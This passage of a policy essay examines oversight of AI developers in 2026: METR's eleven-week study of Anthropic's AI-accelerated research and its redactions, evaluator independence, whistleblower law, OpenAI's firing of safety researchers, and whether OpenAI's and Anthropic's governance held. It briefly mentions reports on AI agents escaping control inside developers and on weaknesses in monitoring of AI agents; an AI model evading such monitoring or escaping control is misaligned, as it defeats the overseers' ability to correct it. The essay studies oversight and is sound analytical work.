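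The simplest improvement would be a dated list of every promise in force, showing each change and whether it strengthened or weakened the promise. Zhu proposes making such a list a legal duty. The EU's AI Office already gets much of the material for one under European law, because companies that signed the Code of Practice must send it each new version of their frameworks within five business days.

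Outsiders would also need a file on each important model, including those the company never released. It should record which safeguards the policy required at the time, when staff first used the model, what the tests found, who objected and what the company expected a delay to cost. For promises about resources, such as OpenAI's 20%, they would need to know how much computing power went to safety research and what the company counted as safety research. Companies could show these records to an auditor without publishing them.

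Anthropic has promised roughly annual outside reviews of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. These should catch a skipped step, but not one that Anthropic had removed from the policy beforehand. To catch that, a reviewer would have to compare the company's conduct with its promises from a year or two earlier as well as with the current text. The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which a company kept a promise even though its own staff had expected this to put it at a serious disadvantage and nobody outside was watching.

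## Can outside evaluators and insiders find out and say what matters?

Outside checks help the public only if somebody can find the important facts and is free to report them. In 2026 some developers let evaluators see far more than before, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the main example so far. Employees see more than any outside evaluator, but they take a greater risk by speaking out.

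### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR set out to determine whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI helping with the research. If each model speeds up work on the next, a company's models could improve faster than its ability to test and control them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or roughly half a year of one person's time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list of this material, which includes measurements from training runs and forecasts for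 a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented".

METR's access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records and its staff's explanations of them, which is a reasonable way to study a company that is trying to be helpful but a poor way to catch one that is lying. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR had acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

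METR published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data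 about equally well. The estimate also falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

From these numbers alone, someone could defend an estimate of almost no acceleration or of nearly a tripling. METR settled on a doubling partly because of other evidence, most of which the public cannot see.

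METR learned things that outsiders could not have worked out. Mowshowitz says that the scores of Anthropic's released models could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR was more cautious, and thought the unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible. Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its staff, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

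Finding the cause of the acceleration was harder. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, which on the simplest reading means that Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. But one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. Even when staff work faster, an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and its result may be useless.

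So even complete access would not have produced a precise answer, because Anthropic didn't have one.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact information and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

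The analysis of bottlenecks is one of the missing pieces. METR found no shortage of data, computing power or anything else that would clearly stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This may be the most worrying conclusion in the assessment, and readers cannot examine the reasoning behind it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports another such conclusion. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" implying that it soon might.

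Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

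The explanation is believable. A good account of how one company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same, which might speed up the whole race. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and Anthropic had the final say over what to remove. Somebody with the authority to see the full text would have to check that each redaction fits the stated reason. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would let legislators see the evidence without revealing it to competitors, provided the legislators kept it secret.

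METR had less trouble with redactions in its spring report on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside four developers. It stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Details of how to speed up research are more useful to a rival than details about that risk, so redactions will probably be a problem again whenever evaluators study the speed of progress.

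Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, and some investors would have taken faster progress as good news. Letting METR publish the estimate is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's candour than letting it publish a failure. METR has published failures too, including weaknesses it reported in March 2026 in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and weaknesses its October review found in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

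### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Readers can more easily see what outside access adds when an evaluator has read both a company's public account and its private one, as happened with the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the public version, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. AI had also made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe that it had doubled the pace of the work.

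The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", which it did not tell the public. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

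The public wording was, strictly speaking, defensible because the central estimate was below 2, but it conveyed little about the chance that the true figure was 2 or more. If a company estimates a speed-up of 1.95 with a standard error of 0.3, that chance is about 43%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would make the chance somewhat lower, but few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed it was so close.

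Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. The July 2026 version has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that AI automation is responsible, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. The two ratios may differ because the policy's baseline is past progress, while the August report compared Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI.

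In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and wrote that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In early November Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted text, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. The public estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so reasonable people could side with either. Anthropic once argued that its older policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing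 so would trigger expensive measures. It faces the same temptation here, which is a reason to let someone outside the company decide.

METR's review corrected a public statement that no other outsider could have corrected, but it came sixteen weeks after the date of the models in question. If progress is twice as fast as before, sixteen weeks now bring as much of it as thirty-two used to. An early warning loses much of its value if one or two newer models already exist by the time the public hears it.

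No one with authority over Anthropic ordered the review. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public before the August review. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which METR later investigated in the autumn. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of reports of such automation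 supported it.

METR handled that review well. Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR updated its review, but it also published its original review, recommended that people read that one, and listed the differences. If it had published only the update, nobody would have known how weak the first argument was.

### Whether METR is independent enough

An evaluator that reports to the public on a company's secrets has to be independent of the company. In the September 2026 essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges questioned whether the evaluator METR is independent of Anthropic. Gyges pointed to the social ties between the two organizations, METR's funding and small staff, the free credit it accepts for using AI models, and Anthropic's ability to take away its access.

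The terms METR set out on 14 October give it sole control of its methods and conclusions, as well as the right to disclose redactions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing in each report any conflict it could not remove. On 15 October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

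The charge about money is the weakest of Gyges's points. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to change a conclusion in exchange for free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data in the Anthropic assessment. It could avoid the question by paying for them. Donations may cause more difficulty later. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and if an evaluator accepted such gifts, even indirectly, it would have donors whose fortunes depended on the company it was judging. METR's disclosures would then mean little unless it named those donors.

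A staff of two and a half people can study one question well in eleven weeks, but cannot watch a company with many projects. METR could do so with more staff, and it now has the money to hire them.

Social ties are hard to assess from outside. Researchers who worry about advanced AI often know one another. A friend at the company may explain to an evaluator what the figures leave out, but friendship may also make the evaluator slower to suspect the company. A conflict-of-interest policy can cover ties to a spouse or a former employer, but it can't so easily address a shared outlook. The best remedy is probably to have some reviews done by people who doubt the enterprise altogether.

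The most serious problem is that the company can withdraw access. METR can buy tokens elsewhere, but only Anthropic can show it Anthropic's unreleased models. An evaluator that hopes to return next year therefore has a selfish reason to keep the company content. This is what Hardin calls encapsulated interest, but here it favors the company rather than the people who rely on the evaluation. The pressure could lead an evaluator to choose a less awkward question, accept a doubtful redaction, or drop a request the company dislikes, even if it never says anything false.

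METR has twice published criticism that Anthropic would have preferred to avoid, which is fairly reassuring about outright favouritism. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what METR would write, or what Anthropic would allow it to write, if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and it is talking to Hugging Face. Using more evaluators makes it less likely that one organisation's blind spots will determine the overall assessment, and it also makes each evaluator easier to replace. Accenture has a business helping clients adopt Claude, so its independence deserves at least as much scrutiny as METR's.

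### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

Good evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. Competition had also pushed fees so low that some barely covered the cost of proper measurements.

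Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's regulator, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, a lottery assigned each plant its auditor, a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, and a separate team repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

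Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did. Many of their reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. These plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest ones.

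The finding about auditors who worked in both groups is the most useful one for AI. It suggests that we learn more by asking who picks METR's staff, pays them and checks their work than by asking whether they are honest. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because nearly all of them began at the same time.

| In the Gujarat experiment | In AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lottery assigned each auditor | Not copied: developers choose their evaluators or approve their staff |
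| A central fund paid a fixed fee | Partly copied: METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess, but no common fund exists |
| Another team repeated some measurements | Hardly copied: redactions keep outsiders from repeating METR's analysis at Anthropic |
| Accurate auditors earned more | Not copied |

Central payment would be the easiest to complete, and Nguyen's proposed grant-maker would provide it. A lottery is harder because only a handful of organisations can do this work, and each needs weeks to learn how a company operates. A lottery could still choose a second team to redo part of the first team's analysis from the same unredacted data.

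Repeating the work would also be less conclusive than it was in Gujarat. Two honest teams that measure the same chimney should get nearly the same reading, so a large gap reveals a bad auditor. But estimates based on Anthropic's benchmark scores could differ as much as 1.1 and 2.9 even if both teams were honest. Until researchers agree on better measures, repeating the work could catch errors like the miscounted survey answer, but it could not reliably tell a biased evaluator from one who made different assumptions.

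METR can only publish its findings, whereas Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off, which helps explain why honest reports led to cleaner air there.

### What employees may tell outsiders

Evaluators mostly find what they ask about. Employees come across problems in their work, and they know about tests the company dropped and objections it overruled. People who knew the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told reporters that the team never got the computing power it was promised, which is how outsiders found out.

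For years OpenAI discouraged insiders from talking. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity.

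In July 2024 McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had put promises similar to OpenAI's into some severance agreements, and said that the company would stop using them and would not enforce the old ones.

Such an agreement does damage even if the company never enforces it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee has nothing to report or is staying silent because talking would cost a fortune. If the agreement is also secret, they do not know there is a reason to question the silence.

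In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these mostly cover illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to do four things:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
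- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the most contentious because a company can reasonably fear that one worried employee will misjudge a danger and publish something that helps attackers. The signatories answered that they would use an adequate confidential channel if one existed.

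California's SB 53 has since met part of their second request. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must keep both the person who reported and the company's directors informed about what happens next. The law also forbids retaliation against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. An employee who reports such a danger is protected even if the company has broken no law, which partly addresses the letter's complaint about legal conduct.

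But SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who found a problem, might have to rely on weaker general laws. To be protected, the employee must also report the concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the matter, rather than to a reporter or an outside evaluator.

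European law is broader in some ways. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in limited cases it protects people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect people nationwide who report AI security flaws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects employees at publicly traded developers if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. Misleading investors about safety might count as fraud, but taking a terrible risk without misleading them would not.

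### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, four weeks after Altman promised outside researchers employee-level access, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

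The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made other staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets evaluators in has to control what they see, and it cannot let each employee decide alone which secrets to share. The researchers may have broken a real rule, but the rule may have been too strict or too vague for anyone to do the job well without breaking it, or OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly against them than against others. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell which of these happened.

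The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever OpenAI's motive was. If twenty people know about a problem and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 33%. METR's work at Anthropic depended on about fifteen interviews, and an evaluator at OpenAI would need staff to speak just as freely.

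SB 53 might not help an employee in this position, because it does not protect telling METR about a danger. Legislators could easily close this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of people whom employees may safely tell, since evaluators already have a duty to keep secrets. Companies could do the same by contract without waiting for a law, and could put in writing which questions staff may answer without asking permission.

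An investigator whom OpenAI neither employs nor chooses could compare the three researchers' messages with the policies in force at the time. The most telling check would be whether OpenAI also fired employees who shared similar information for ordinary business reasons.

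## Have company charters and boards held under pressure?

Rules that bind a company are useful only if they hold when its leaders, staff or investors want to get around them. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, because people with a lot of money at stake have repeatedly tried to change its rules. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a shorter and less eventful record. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts, is a useful comparison because it has made many decisions in public.

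### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit whose founders wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its board held all the formal power and answered to no shareholders. But training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get everything above that.

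The cap on investors' returns depended on the board's willingness to refuse money. OpenAI kept needing more capital, and each new investor could ask for better terms. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would make it six times as high after ten years. In 2025 OpenAI abandoned the cap for what Altman called "a normal capital structure". No investor is known to have collected the maximum before then. The cap was meant to benefit the public, but nobody represented the public when OpenAI negotiated with investors.

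### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, as they were entitled to do, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want him back as well as loyalty. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he was one of the four directors on the six-member board who had dismissed Altman, and the dismissal had needed all four of their votes.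 On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

The New York Times reported that Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors, had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of a charter that put humanity ahead of investors. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped its work, because Microsoft supplied its computers and had a licence to its technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time, "We are below them, above them, around them." The board could dismiss an executive but couldn't keep the staff, so if the directors had held firm, many of the same researchers would probably have carried on at a company with no charitable mission.

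The directors also gave almost no reasons, so employees had little to weigh against Altman's popularity. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The same pressure would have defeated the directors whether or not they were right about Altman, though they did get him to accept the investigation and stay off the board until March 2024.

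### The plan to end the non-profit's control

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control of its business. Investors had a lot of practical power over this decision. Those who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A later round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

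The board that had reinstated Altman supported the plan, so any resistance had to come from outside. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing the plan on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated.

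In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It still disputed the petition, telling Bonta ten days later in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

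Jennings's office says OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. That account makes the office look good, but OpenAI also credited its talks with them, along with advice from civic leaders. Former employees and Musk were attacking the plan too, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The attorneys general are still the most likely cause, because they could have gone to court on the charity's behalf and OpenAI could not replace them.

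OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave something to everyone who could obstruct it. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their value. Microsoft received a 27% stake, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. The attorneys general secured the non-profit's control over the business and its safety committee's power to halt a release.

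The deal also ended the non-profit board's sole authority to decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had depended partly on that decision. Under the new deal, an independent panel had to confirm the board's decision.

Critics thought the non-profit's victory was hollow. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board did try in 2023, but its failure arguably supports his point. OpenAI has since kept at least one promise that outsiders can check, which was to give the non-profit's board, within a year, two directors who did not also sit on the business's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September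 2026 appears to have supplied the second, about a month before the deadline. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, also in September, its safety chief cited company standards, so it is unclear whether the safety committee played any part.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, asked a court to undo the change. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves from a charity. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the non-profit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. Musk owned a rival developer, xAI, which would have benefited if he had won. His claims therefore need careful examination, but a rival's lawsuit can still enforce a charity's rules.

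Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026 with a jury that had only an advisory role. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict on 18 May. The jurors answered only questions about timing, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

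The dispute over dates matters for any charter that a company changes gradually. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports OpenAI's argument that the three-year limit had run out, because Musk stopped giving directly in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. A donor who had sued in 2019 might well have lost too, because the charity still controlled the company and the caps were still in place. If each step looks harmless, a donor can easily miss the deadline for one claim before there is enough evidence to win another. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such cases, which is another advantage of public enforcement.

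The lawsuit did make evidence public. Sutskever testified in 2025 that before Altman's dismissal he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The public might have judged the board differently if it had known this in November 2023.

### Anthropic's trust in use

Anthropic's trust has never publicly disagreed with the company's management. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a description of the trust's design by lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that Anthropic regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment". Almost all of the trust's public results so far have been appointments.

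The trust put Jay Kreps, a software executive, on Anthropic's board in May 2024, and Netflix's co-founder, Reed Hastings, a year later. By October 2026 it had also chosen Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen Liddell, so loops had to work out by elimination that it was the trust. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty five months later. When Liddell joined, the trust had chosen three of the six directors, so its choices can have formed a majority for at most a few months before October.

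The trust has also had trouble keeping its seats full. Anthropic designed it for five trustees, and only Neil Buddy Shah remains from the original five. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October and that Cuéllar's seat remained open.

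There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic. But trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested, and a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A rule that trustees must wait two years before joining Anthropic would remove most of that incentive.

On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Until Anthropic filed them with its prospectus, neither critics nor supporters could establish whether the trust had any power.

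The absence of conflict could mean that the trust works well. Kahn notes that trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and managers may drop a plan if they expect the trustees to object. The absence of conflict could equally mean that the trustees rarely object. In February 2026, when Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, the board approved the change unanimously, including at least two directors the trust had chosen. Those directors may have found the arguments convincing, as some outside critics eventually did, or they may have been unwilling to oppose the founders.

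Suppose an effective trust would have had a 20% chance of a public clash with management by now, and a powerless one a 5% chance. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should, after three years without a clash, lower the chance that the trust is effective only from 50% to 46%. The lack of a clash is therefore almost no evidence either way. A yearly list of the decisions that managers brought to the trustees, with the number that managers changed as a result, would be much more informative and need not reveal any secrets.

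Future tests will be harder because Anthropic has committed to buy so much computing power. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, although Anthropic expects to keep growing. Directors who want to delay a model will have to consider how the company would pay its suppliers, even though the suppliers have no vote on the decision.

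### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, began hearing cases in October 2020. Meta funded it by putting an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so that members would not immediately lose their pay over a ruling Meta disliked.

The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless obeying them would break the law. Its recommendations on general policy are advisory, though Meta has to respond to them publicly. The board used both powers in a 2023 case about a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta followed the board's order to remove the video but declined its recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

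Meta has generally obeyed the binding rulings. By the board's own count in 2025, the company had carried out or made progress on about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable record for non-binding advice, but the figure counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change that costs Meta money, and "progress" can mean very little. The board also makes few binding rulings. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals from users and published full decisions on about a dozen. It picks cases that raise wider questions, so its influence extends beyond the cases it decides.

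Meta's Oversight Board could not rule on how Meta ranks posts, sells advertising or designs its products. It also relied on Meta for information. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed that a programme called cross-check exempted millions of prominent users from some or all of Meta's normal enforcement, and the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. In January 2025 Meta ended outside fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", but had no power to reverse them.

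An AI developer could easily create a body with the same weakness. If a committee can only decide whether a model meets the company's safety framework, executives who dislike its decisions can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's safety committee has more power on paper, because it can stop a model even if the model meets every published threshold.

### Why some constraints held

OpenAI's non-profit kept control in 2025 largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could refuse to let it give up control, and needed nothing from the company. In 2023 the staff were able to defeat the directors by threatening to work elsewhere, but that threat would not have moved an attorney general. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort, though OpenAI denied planning to leave. Having two officials involved also helped,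 because Delaware would have kept its authority over the charity even if OpenAI had moved.

OpenAI's public documents gave the attorneys general, and the groups that petitioned them, specific commitments to defend. OpenAI had stated its charitable purpose in its founding papers and published its charter in 2018, so it could not plausibly claim that its mission had always been to earn money for investors. But publication was not enough to protect the profit cap, because investors could refuse to fund the next generation of models and the attorneys general chose to defend control over safety decisions rather than a limit on returns.

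Legal permission to put the public first does not ensure that directors will do so. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that Gadinis thinks the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interest in who owned the company. But they would still have had to choose to reject the offer while shareholders pressed them to accept it.

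This evidence comes mainly from one company. Its tests were also not independent of one another, because the directors who faced the later ones took office as a result of the first board's loss. The attorneys general prevailed in one dispute, which is too little to show whether they usually would. They were also defending a charity, and no charity controls Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The failures are somewhat more informative because they show specific ways to get around a constraint, which designers can try to block. No board or trust in these cases stopped a profitable model that management wanted to release.

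### What would count as a fair test

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. This is a good question because a company that has just disappointed its shareholders has the strongest reason to overrule whoever is delaying a release.

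In a fair test, a company would have a finished model that customers want, and a rival would already be selling something similar. OpenAI's safety committee or the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust would refuse to release the model because of a danger to outsiders, against the chief executive's wishes. The delay would have to be expensive. For example, losing a tenth of its revenue would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion a quarter at its recent rate. Outsiders would also need to know about the refusal and the reason for it, or they could mistake it for an ordinary technical delay.

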